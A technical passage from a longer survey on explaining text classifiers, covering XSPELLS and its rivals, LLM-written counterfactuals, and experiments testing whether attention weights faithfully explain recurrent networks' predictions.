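(newly covered candidates) − (distance from z) / d₀

and stops at five, or earlier if no value is above zero. This rule counts the cost of distance twice, which makes a mathematical guarantee possible: the coverage of the chosen set minus its cost is at least half the coverage of the best possible set minus the full cost of that set. The proof needs coverage to have diminishing returns, meaning that a candidate never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it.

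Suppose candidate A is at distance 1 from z, B at 1.2 and C at 2, so that d₀ is 1. XSPELLS picks A first, which covers five candidates and has a value of 5 − 1 = 4. If B shares four of its five neighbours with A, its value is now 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. If C covers five new candidates, its value is 5 − 2 = 3, so XSPELLS picks C next. If it chose by distance alone, it would pick B. With only these three candidates to choose from, XSPELLS then stops, although adding B would have raised h slightly, from 8.5 to 8.9.

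When Lampridis and colleagues compared the two ways of choosing sentences, the new one scored higher on h. They acknowledge that this was expected, because only the new method is designed to maximise h. The two methods performed about equally well on the other measures, so there is no evidence yet that readers learn more from the varied set.

### The experiments

The 2022 experiments used five collections of short texts, each with two labels: hateful or neutral tweets, positive or negative film reviews, spam or genuine YouTube comments, true or false political claims, and questions about an entity or about something else. The average text length ranged from 9 to 22 words across the collections. Lampridis and colleagues trained two black-box classifiers on each collection, a random forest of 100 trees and a recurrent neural network built around an LSTM, but did not test the method on a transformer.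 Accuracy ranged from about 0.9 on the YouTube comments to about 0.6 on the political claims, where both classifiers did little better than guessing.

The experiment did use a transformer as a generator. Besides their own autoencoders, Lampridis and colleagues used Optimus, a variational autoencoder that joins a BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder. Its developers had trained it on Wikipedia. Lampridis and colleagues turned SMOTE off for Optimus. The table gives the Optimus results for about 100 texts per collection.

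| Texts | Black box | Fidelity, XSPELLS | Fidelity, LIME | Coherence, XSPELLS | Coherence, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets (hate) | Forest | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Tweets (hate) | Network | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Film reviews | Forest | 0.97 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Film reviews | Network | 0.97 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| YouTube comments | Forest | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
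| YouTube comments | Network | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Political claims | Forest | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Political claims | Network | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Questions | Forest | 0.97 | 0.52 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Questions | Network | 0.97 | 0.37 | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Fidelity is the share of neighbours on which the surrogate gives the same label as the classifier, so 1 is perfect. Coherence measures stability, and values closer to 1 are better. On these figures, XSPELLS imitates the classifier far better than LIME but is usually a little less stable, though both comparisons have serious problems.

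### Why the fidelity figures are so high

Lampridis and colleagues measured the tree's fidelity on the same neighbours they had used to train it. A decision tree with no depth limit can keep splitting until every training point has its own leaf. It would reach a fidelity of 1 on 200 distinct points even if their labels were random and it had learned nothing about the classifier. A meaningful test would use neighbours that were not in the training set.

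*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* introduces two rival methods and makes the same point about depth. In its rerun of XSPELLS on Amazon and Yelp reviews, fidelity was 1.000 for all four combinations of dataset and classifier. LIME's linear model, which cannot memorise its neighbours as easily, scored between 0.90 and 0.96.

The comparison with LIME is also uneven, because each surrogate was tested on its own neighbours, which were generated sentences for XSPELLS and shortened texts for LIME. The classifier may be easier to imitate on one set than on the other. A fair comparison would test both surrogates on the same unseen texts.

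LIME's figures are hard to reconcile. In 2020 Lampridis and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.91 for LIME with the neural network on film reviews, but in 2022 the figure for the same collection and a similar network was 0.21. If that were the share of matching labels, the surrogate would be doing much worse than chance on a two-label task, and reversing all its answers would raise the score to 0.79. The later figures may instead be R², which LIME's software reports and which measures the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model captures. An R² of 0.21 would be unremarkable. Whatever the cause, the large gap in the table is not good evidence that XSPELLS is more faithful than LIME.

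### Stability and usefulness

To calculate coherence, Lampridis and colleagues take a text, its nearest neighbour in the collection and its tenth-nearest neighbour. They measure how much the words in the explanation change between the text and each neighbour, and divide each change by the distance between the texts. Coherence is the ratio of the result for the tenth neighbour to the result for the first:

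C = (explanation change to 10th / distance to 10th) ÷ (explanation change to 1st / distance to 1st)

XSPELLS was less stable than LIME in nine of the ten rows of the table, but in five of the ten the difference was not statistically significant. Lampridis and colleagues expected some loss of stability because LIME can use only words from the text, while XSPELLS brings in new ones.

The index is a weak test, though, because a method that gives random words as explanations could score close to 1. If no two of its explanations have a word in common, the explanation change is 1 for both neighbours, and C is the distance to the first neighbour divided by the distance to the tenth. Short texts share few words, so these distances might be 0.8 and 0.9, which gives C = 0.89, about as close to 1 as many of the scores for XSPELLS. Running a method several times on the same text would be a more direct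 test, particularly for a method that relies on random draws.

Lampridis and colleagues also tested whether the sentences help a reader, using a very simple classifier in place of a person. The classifier receives a few exemplars and counter-exemplars, finds the one that shares the most distinctive words with the original text, and copies its label. The copied label usually matched the black box's label, even with only one or two sentences of each kind. The classifier did clearly worse with random training texts of each label instead.

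This shows that the exemplars resemble the text more than the counter-exemplars do. But random texts are a weak baseline, because XSPELLS deliberately picks sentences near the original. A stronger baseline would be the nearest real texts with each label, which need no generator. The stand-in also has to predict only the label of the text that XSPELLS has just explained, whereas a person who understood the classifier should be able to predict its labels for new texts. Lampridis and colleagues call experiments with people the gold standard, but neither paper includes any.

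### Neighbours of the wrong sentence

If the decoder cannot recover the original text from z, the points around z are neighbours of some other sentence. Lampridis and colleagues measured the reconstruction error by comparing the words of each text with those of its reconstruction, giving rare words more weight. The error ranges from 0, when the two texts have the same words, to 1, when they have none in common.

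The researchers' own autoencoder, trained on separate texts from the same collection, had an error of 0.95 on both the tweets and the film reviews. They considered this too high and left the autoencoder out of the main experiments. When they trained it on the texts to be explained, the errors fell to 0.26 and 0.58. That might suit a developer debugging a classifier on a fixed set of texts, but not a service that must explain new comments. For new texts they used Optimus, whose errors on the tweets and film reviews were also 0.95.

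Lampridis and colleagues defend Optimus by arguing that it preserves meaning while changing the wording, which would count as an error if only the words were compared. The YouTube examples support this, but others don't. For the question "what is money made of", Optimus produced the exemplar "where does american postage go to college". The earlier results are also puzzling. In 2020 Lampridis and colleagues described an autoencoder trained on separate texts, yet they reported errors of 0.26 and 0.59, almost the same as the later errors for texts the autoencoder had seen in training.

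Some of the printed examples suggest that poor reconstruction affects the explanations. With one generator, the random forest labels the comment "check out this video on youtube" as spam. With Optimus, Lampridis and colleagues report that the forest misclassified it, and the exemplars are harmless remarks such as "best song for dancing". A fixed classifier would give the comment the same label regardless of the generator, so either the forest changed between the two runs or XSPELLS explained the label of the reconstructed sentence instead of the comment. The second possibility is plausible because XSPELLS, as formally described, sorts the neighbours by whether they have the same label as the reconstruction. The film review and the question show the same discrepancy.

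Another weakness is that XSPELLS draws its points at random. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, argue that random sampling explores such a high-dimensional space poorly. Suppose that XSPELLS draws its 600 points from a standard normal distribution with 500 dimensions, and that z is a typical point of the same distribution. Nearly all the points then lie between 29 and 34 units from z, and the nearest 200 lie between 29 and 31, so the "neighbours" are hardly closer than the points that XSPELLS discards. Even a close point may decode to a sentence with many changed words, as *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (2023) notes of XSPELLS and similar methods.

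XSPELLS is also limited to short texts, because its autoencoders don't scale to long ones. *X-SPELLS-V2*, by Lampridis, State and colleagues, provides the programs for its own autoencoders, but users who want to run the code with Optimus have to download Optimus separately and adapt its scripts.

### Searching near the decision boundary

Cai and colleagues also used generated neighbours but found them differently. Their method, XPROAX, starts from real texts that are close to the original and have the opposite label. It moves step by step through the latent space, first between pairs of these texts and then from them towards the original, and keeps the closest sentences that still have the opposite label. After several rounds, the neighbours cluster near where the label changes. The surrogate is a linear model of words, so readers can interpret its coefficients. XPROAX also uses a type of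 autoencoder that reconstructs its input more accurately.

The 2023 follow-up, *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, compares XSPELLS with an improved method, XPROAX, on the Yelp review "the desserts were very bland". XSPELLS returned exemplars such as "the only real german food", and its frequent words for the negative label were "within", "num" and "days". XPROAX returned the counter-exemplar "the desserts were very good", which differs from the review by one word. It also produced "the sausage were very good", which the classifier labelled negative. In the classifier's training data, "sausage" appeared more than four times as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. LIME could not have found this error because "sausage" was not in the review.

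The follow-up also tests whether the words a method marks as important matter to the classifier, by removing or adding them and measuring the drop in the classifier's confidence. The drop was 0.11 to 0.29 for XSPELLS, 0.20 to 0.51 for LIME, and 0.50 to 0.83 for the improved XPROAX. The comparison is somewhat unfair to XSPELLS because it treats word frequencies as importance scores, which they were never meant to be. XSPELLS took about 14 seconds per text, while LIME took at most 0.11 seconds.

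The second method in the follow-up, XPROB, uses no neural generator. It takes real sentences with the opposite label and inserts words from the original text where common word pairs suggest they fit. This takes about a second and avoids using one black box to explain another, but the sentences are often ungrammatical. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) reports that XPROB generally matches XPROAX.

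### Counterfactuals written by language models

A counter-exemplar is a type of counterfactual, an altered input that changes the classifier's decision. Two other methods, both from 2021, produce counterfactuals by using a language model to edit the text itself. MiCE, by Ross and colleagues, blanks out the words that most affect the prediction and has a language model fill the gaps so that the label changes. Polyjuice, by Wu and colleagues, makes edits of a chosen kind, such as adding a negation, without targeting a particular classifier. Both keep most of the original sentence, whereas XSPELLS often does not.

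Large language models made such edits easy. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) asks GPT-4o for the smallest change that reverses a sentence's sentiment, and gives it the example of turning "I love this movie" into "I dislike this movie". But an edit made this way may not change the label another classifier assigns. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) therefore tests each edit on the classifier. A language model proposes an edit and a BERT classifier labels the new sentence. If the label has not changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again, stopping at the first edit that changes the label.

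When Llama 3.3 70B edited the texts using its own written criticism as feedback, iFlip changed BERT's label for 99.6% of film reviews and 90% of news articles. A single request without feedback changed 92% and 42%, respectively. The feedback also led to heavier rewriting. For news articles, the average similarity between the original and edited text fell from 0.71 to 0.53.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the editor the words that most influenced BERT's prediction, according to four methods for scoring tokens. For Llama, this worked no better than giving it BERT's confidence. They ran a user study, which was never done for XSPELLS, and participants preferred iFlip to two simpler methods. The study had only three participants and ten examples, so it is too small to establish much.

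### Asking a model about its own decisions

When the classifier is a chat model, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well seven models answer this question. They used small artificial data sets, such as one of houses described by floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and had each model predict whether each house cost more than $1.5 million. They collected the model's prediction for every possible house, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse its answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it in a new conversation.

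Without further instructions, the models nearly always gave a counterfactual that worked, but it was usually far from the smallest. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 answered in 46% of cases with the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of every kind of room. Such an extreme example doesn't show where the model's boundary between cheap and expensive lies. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On a similar task about incomes, the share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average.

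When asked to compare distances, o3 always picked the closest of four houses, so poor arithmetic does not explain this. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of a DeepSeek model's reasoning traces and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer, but reasoned as if the question were about some other system. Telling it to predict its own behaviour raised the share of working counterfactuals only from 21% to 23%. Newer models have since replaced all seven models, so the exact figures may be out of date. But Mayne and colleagues suspect a general cause, which is that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

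Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to supply such a reward. For each training text, they blanked out one word at a time to find the word that most affected the model's prediction, then replaced it with a word that suited another label. They trained the model to give the resulting sentence as its counterfactual. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the share of one-word counterfactuals that changed the prediction rose from 30% to 60% for the sentiment of tweets and from 5% to 42% for news topics. For a third task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 24% to 19%. Even after training, a model's counterfactuals need the check built into XSPELLS and iFlip, which run the classifier on the new sentence.

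## Jain and Wallace: testing attention against other measures of importance

One run of the classifier is enough to check a counterfactual sentence, but not an attention heatmap, so Jain and Wallace first had to decide what should be true if heatmaps were faithful. They named two properties:

- Attention weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, such as gradient importance and leave-one-out importance.
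- Different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, the alternative weights are as plausible an explanation as the original ones.

In their experiments, neither property held consistently for the BiLSTM, the recurrent network with one attention layer on top. The first property held much better for a simpler network that encodes each word separately.

### Models and tasks

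The networks differ only in the encoder, the part that turns words into hidden states. The BiLSTM reads the text in both directions, so each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text. The simpler "averaging" encoder transforms each word's vector separately. Jain and Wallace mainly report results for additive attention, and found generally comparable results with dot-product attention.

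In seven of the tasks, the network assigns a text one of two labels. SST consists of sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 words, and IMDB of whole reviews, averaging 179. The other datasets contain tweets that may mention a drug's side effects, posts about baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups), news articles about business or world affairs (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words each. The network has to detect diabetes in one set and tell chronic from acute anaemia in the other. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering, on CNN articles and on short artificial stories called bAbI, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

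### Kendall's tau

To compare attention with another measure, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by both and calculated Kendall's tau. It considers every pair of words and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose that "dull", "slow" and "film" have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and gradient importances of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. Both measures rank "dull" first, but they order "slow" and "film" differently. They agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on a share of pairs equal to (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.40 means 70% agreement.

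Jain and Wallace calculated gradient importance by taking the absolute value of the gradient while holding the attention weights fixed. This measures how much the output would change if a word varied slightly but the attention weights stayed as shown in the heatmap.

### Weak agreement in the BiLSTM

The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure. Where a cell has two figures, they are for the two labels.

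| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
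| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

For the BiLSTM on 20 Newsgroups, attention and gradients rank only 54% to 57% of word pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. Most of the other correlations are positive but modest. They also vary between short texts, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on SST.

On IMDB and the discharge summaries, the correlation was statistically significant for nearly every text, compared with fewer than 60% of texts on SST. The IMDB and discharge texts are longer, and even a weak correlation becomes significant when there are more words to rank. The higher rate therefore does not mean that attention is a better guide on those tasks.

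Gradient and leave-one-out importance agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The only exception was the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter dispute much of the rest of the work but found this part convincing.

### Why a recurrent encoder loosens the link

The difference between the two encoders follows from how the output depends on each word. *Staying True to Your Word* shows that the prediction of such a network can be written in terms of one score per position:

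p = σ(α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight at position i, and sᵢ is the score that the final layer would give if all the attention were on that position. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the total into a probability.

With the averaging encoder, sᵢ depends only on word i. If xᵢ stands for that word's input and the weights are fixed, the gradient is

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · αᵢ · ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ

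The attention weight directly multiplies the gradient, so some agreement between the two is built in. With the BiLSTM, every score can depend on every word, and the gradient becomes

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · (α₁ ∂s₁/∂xᵢ + … + αₙ ∂sₙ/∂xᵢ)

When an encoder mixes information across positions, a word can matter a great deal even if its own position gets almost no weight, because information about it reaches the output through other positions. Holding the attention weights fixed does not explain the whole gap between the encoders, since the averaging encoder's correlations were still higher, by about 0.375 on average, in the leave-one-out test, which lets the weights change.

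Training a BiLSTM classifier to predict labels does little to make each hidden state retain information about the word at its position, because a state that has lost this information can still be enough to predict the label. *Staying True to Your Word* estimated how much of this information the hidden states retained. For frequent words in SST, the estimate was 2.3 for an ordinary BiLSTM and 5.1 for one that added each word's vector to its hidden state.

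The hidden states also tend to resemble one another. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured the average cosine similarity between an LSTM's hidden states and their mean. It was 0.68 on SST and 0.77 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 0.25 and 0.13 for vectors pointing in random directions. A weighted sum of nearly identical vectors is nearly the same whatever the weights are. In such a network, moving a large weight from "waste" to another word may change the result very little.

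### Shuffling the weights

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a trained network's attention weights across the positions in a text, keeping the hidden states fixed. They did this 100 times per text and recorded the median total variation distance (TVD) from the original prediction.

For many texts the median was small, even when most of the original attention weight was on one word. A reader of the heatmap would have attributed these predictions to that word, but moving its weight to a random position made little difference.

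But the change can be small in many texts and large in others. *Staying True to Your Word* also shuffled the weights of a BiLSTM and measured the effect on its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the class with the share of texts in the class that the network flags. The score fell by 5 points on SST (from 84), 13 on IMDB (from 88) and 22 on the anaemia summaries (from 92), so attention clearly mattered to some of these predictions.

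Stacking more recurrent layers made the attention weights matter less. On IMDB, the loss from shuffling them shrank from 13.4 points with one layer to 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. These results are preliminary, but they are consistent with mixing as the cause, since each extra layer can spread information further. Mohankumar and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by training an LSTM with a penalty for similar hidden states. The similarity on SST fell from 0.68 to 0.20, while accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%. Across their tasks, shuffling the attention weights of networks trained this way changed the output significantly.

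### Searching for very different weights

Random shuffles show what usually happens, but a single very different set of weights with the same prediction would be enough to show that a heatmap is not unique. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for one deliberately, separately for each text. In its simplest form, the search looks for weights α′ that

maximise JSD(α′, α), subject to TVD(p(α′), p(α)) ≤ ε

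where α is the original set of weights and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The limit ε was 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has many more possible outputs. The actual procedure looked for several alternatives at once and also rewarded them for differing from one another. It adjusted the weights step by step with a heavy penalty for exceeding ε. Jain and Wallace then reported the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the limit.

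In many texts this came close to the maximum of 0.69, so the new weights were almost entirely on different words. Such alternatives were somewhat harder to find when the original attention concentrated on one word, but the tendency was weak.

The best-known case is a review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", where the attention heatmap highlights "waste". The search found weights that highlight "was" instead, and the output was still 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006, and the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between attention and gradients was 0.29. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap that singles out either one is misleading.

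The example shows that a word's importance cannot be inferred from the attention weight at its position. The network may still have needed to read "waste" to reach its prediction. The BiLSTM had already processed the whole review when the search began, so the hidden state at "was" may well contain information about "waste".

The limit of 0.01 is also less strict than it looks when the network is confident, because large changes in the total can then change the probability very little. For this review, the search could accept any output between 0 and 0.02. The original total in the formula above is about −4.6, but any total below −3.9 would have been acceptable, however low.

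An example from question answering is less convincing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reproduces a story in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden, followed by the question "Where is Sandra?" The original attention is on "garden" in the sentence about Sandra. Moving it to "garden" in the sentence about John changes the output by only 0.003. As Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, it is unsurprising that attending to the same word elsewhere in the text gives the same answer.

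### The diabetes exception

Attention behaved much more as an explanation should when the network predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights then changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. For patients without diabetes, the search easily found such weights.

Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a discharge summary are near-certain signs of diabetes. Their positions would have scores far from all the others, so the prediction would depend on whether they received enough weight. In a summary without such words, attention can move from one uninformative position to another with no effect on the prediction. *Staying True to Your Word* found that predictions on this task depended so heavily on the learned weights that replacing them with shuffled or equal ones reduced the F1 score to 0.

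### A two-word example

An example with two words shows how very different attention weights can give nearly the same prediction. Suppose the scores for a positive label are 2.0 at the first word and 1.9 at the second. With attention weights of (0.9, 0.1), the total is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 1.99. With weights of (0.1, 0.9), it is 1.91. The first row of the table gives the resulting probabilities, and the second row repeats the calculation with the second word's score changed to −1.9.

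| Scores | Probability with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Probability with weights (0.1, 0.9) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.9 | 0.880 | 0.871 | 0.009 |
| 2.0 and −1.9 | 0.833 | 0.181 | 0.652 |

The JSD between the two sets of weights is the same in both rows:

JSD = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

In the first row, the change is below the limit of 0.01, so Jain and Wallace's search would accept the reversed weights as an alternative. The prediction therefore did not depend on which of the two words got most of the attention, and it would be wrong to conclude from the heatmap that the text was positive because of the first word rather than the second.

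This result does not prove that the original weights misdescribe the calculation, since with those weights the first word supplied 1.80 of the total of 1.99. It also does not prove that attention weights make no difference in general. The same reversal changes the label in the second row, so the test's outcome depends on the scores as well as the weights.

The example also shows that attention can agree perfectly with leave-one-out importance and still fail the test of alternative weights. If deleting either word leaves the other's score unchanged, the leave-one-out importances are about 0.010 for the first word and 0.001 for the second. The first word also has the larger attention weight, so τ is 1.

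Real networks can resemble the first row. *Staying True to Your Word* took a sentence from SST and calculated the prediction that each position would give on its own. In an ordinary BiLSTM, most positions, including those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* rightly concludes from the alternative weights only that observing one attention pattern does not prove that the pattern was necessary.

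### How irrelevant words lower tau

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that τ may understate the agreement, because it counts the order of two irrelevant words as much as the order of two decisive ones. For example, suppose that two measures agree completely on the two most important words of a 20-word review, but rank the other 18 in unrelated orders. Of the 190 pairs of words, the 37 that include at least one of the top two all match, while the other 153 cancel out on average. The expected τ is only 37/190, or about 0.19, even though both measures identify the same two words as most important.

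Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out importance just as much, but it doesn't. The averaging encoder's higher correlations are also hard to explain if noise is the main problem. These are good reasons to think that the BiLSTM's attention really is different, but they leave open whether it agrees with the other measures on the few words that matter most.

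Neely and Schouten (2020) examined that possibility in *Sparse attention is consistent with feature importance*. When they repeated the original test, they found somewhat lower correlations, between 0.19 and 0.32 on SST and IMDB. They then replaced softmax with a function that sets many weights to exactly zero, and compared only the top k words, where k was the number of words with non-zero weights. With additive attention, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to between 0.72 and 0.83, though it varied widely from text to text. But with dot-product attention on SST, it was only 0.26 for one label and 0.03 for the other. Attention and gradients therefore seem able to agree on the top words, but not reliably.

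Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which compares values instead of ranks, so a few large values count for more. For an ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on SST, 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. But Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) report in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* that Pearson's correlation and τ gave similar results when they compared attention with five newer attribution methods, which also score tokens by importance. The choice of statistic may explain much of the difference on 20 Newsgroups, but using Pearson's correlation does not reliably make attention agree with other measures of importance.

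### No measure is the ground truth

A low correlation between two measures of importance does not show which one is wrong. Jain and Wallace say that they do not treat gradients or leave-one-out importance as the ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. But they consider it a warning sign that attention correlates poorly with several measures whose meaning is clear.

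How serious this warning is depends on how well the other measures agree with each other. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) calculated this agreement for the same five attribution methods, which include LIME, leaving out pairs of methods that are closely related by design. The table gives the average τ over five tasks.

| Network | Among the attribution methods | Between attention and these methods |
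|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

For the BiLSTM, attention agreed less with the attribution methods than they did with one another, as Jain and Wallace found. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, Neely and colleagues combined attention across layers and found that the attribution methods agreed even less with one another than with attention. If poor agreement disqualified attention there, it would disqualify the other methods too. Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation.

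We should expect some disagreement because the methods measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they compute the same kind of quantity. By that standard, Jain and Wallace's correlations show that an attention weight is not a substitute for gradient or leave-one-out importance in a BiLSTM, but they don't rule out that it measures something else.

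### More than one sufficient explanation

Jain and Wallace's last major caveat is that the alternative weights may also be a valid explanation. If a review contains several phrases that would each justify a negative label, two heatmaps that highlight different phrases could both be right, because each would show a sufficient reason, though not every reason. Jain and Wallace think a model should highlight all the plausible explanations in such a case, but they accept that others may be satisfied with one.

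This defence fits the two-word case, where both words support the label, better than it fits the "waste" review, where few readers would accept "was" as a reason for calling a film bad. If the hidden state at "was" contains the information that made the review negative, the position may be a sufficient reason for the network, but the reader cannot see that reason from the word printed in the heatmap.

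The search also does not account for how the network computes its attention. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the experiment separates the weights from the model that learned to produce them.

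## Serrano and Smith: removing attention weights until the decision changes

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention explains a whole prediction in terms of the words in the text. At about the same time, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) asked the narrower question of whether attention weights rank the importance of the attention layer's own inputs, the hidden states, regardless of what the encoder had done to the words. If they do, removing a hidden state with a larger weight should affect the output more than removing one with a smaller weight, whatever information each contains. Serrano and Smith regard this as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet.

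### Setting a weight to zero

The test starts from a trained classifier and one text. Serrano and Smith set one or more attention weights to zero, rescale the others so that they add up to 1 again, and rerun only the output layer. The hidden states stay the same. If R is the set of removed positions, each remaining weight becomes

α′ₖ = αₖ / (1 − sum of the weights in R)

They then measure the JSD between the old and new label probabilities and check whether the most probable label has changed, which they call a decision flip.

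The rescaling keeps the weighted sum of hidden states at a normal size. Without it, removing a weight of 0.9 would shrink the sum to roughly a tenth of its usual size, and the output layer never received such small vectors in training. The prediction might then change because the vector is too small rather than because a hidden state is missing.

Researchers now also remove attention weights in transformers and call this "attention knockout". *WISH* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, shows that blocking some tokens before the softmax scales up all the remaining weights by the same factor. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses knockout to estimate how much a language model's earlier reasoning steps matter. It treats the result as an approximation, because the removed step has already influenced the key and value vectors of later steps.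 Serrano and Smith's test also leaves this kind of influence in place, but they deliberately excluded the encoder from their question.

Suppose a network labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and one review has three sentences. Weights and scores combine as they did in the earlier two-word example.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| We came on a Tuesday. | 0.5 | 0.4 |
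| The food was superb. | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| The service was slow. | 0.2 | −2.0 |

The total is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.7, so the probability of a positive label is 0.67. Removing the sentence about Tuesday leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The total rises to 1.0 and the probability to 0.73, so the label stays positive, and the JSD is about 0.002. Removing the sentence about the food instead leaves weights of 0.71 and 0.29. The total falls to −0.29 and the probability to 0.43, so the label flips to negative, and the JSD is about 0.03. The sentence with the most attention therefore affects the decision less than the sentence with the second most.

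With two labels, removing item i from a text with total T changes the total by

αᵢ (T − sᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

The effect depends on both the weight and how far the item's score sᵢ is from the total. If every sentence has about the same score as the whole review, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, however large its weight.

### Hierarchical attention networks

The experiments build on the hierarchical attention network (HAN), which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. A recurrent encoder computes a hidden state for each word in a sentence, and an attention layer combines these states into one sentence vector. A second encoder and attention layer then combine the sentence vectors into one document vector, which the output layer uses to classify the document.

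Yang and colleagues presented the weights as insight into which words and sentences contribute to a decision. In Yelp reviews, for example, the word "good" tended to get more weight the higher the rating was. But learned weights are evidently not essential for these tasks, because a version of the network that averaged words and sentences was nearly as accurate. It scored 67.0% against the full network's 68.2% on Yelp reviews from 2013, and 75.2% against 75.8% on Yahoo Answers.

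Serrano and Smith tested only the final attention layer, which in a HAN weighs sentences. They also trained a "flat" network (FLAN) with a single attention layer over all the words. Both designs came in three versions:

- with a recurrent encoder, which can carry information across the whole sequence;
- with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each position only with its two nearest neighbours on either side;
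- with no encoder.

They trained each of these six networks on four datasets, giving 24 models. Yahoo Answers has ten topics, IMDB has ten ratings, and Amazon and Yelp have five ratings each. Average text length ranges from 4 sentences (Amazon) to 16 (IMDB). The HAN with recurrent encoders got 75% of the Yahoo topics right but only 50% to 63% of the ratings. The test still works despite these errors, because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful.

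### Removing one weight

Serrano and Smith first removed the item with the largest weight and, separately, another item chosen at random. The table gives the results for the HAN with recurrent encoders, as percentages of the test documents.

| Data | Only the top item flips the label | Only the random item does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
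| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals flipped the label, it was usually the removal of the top item. Removing the top item also nearly always changed the output more, as measured by JSD, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close.

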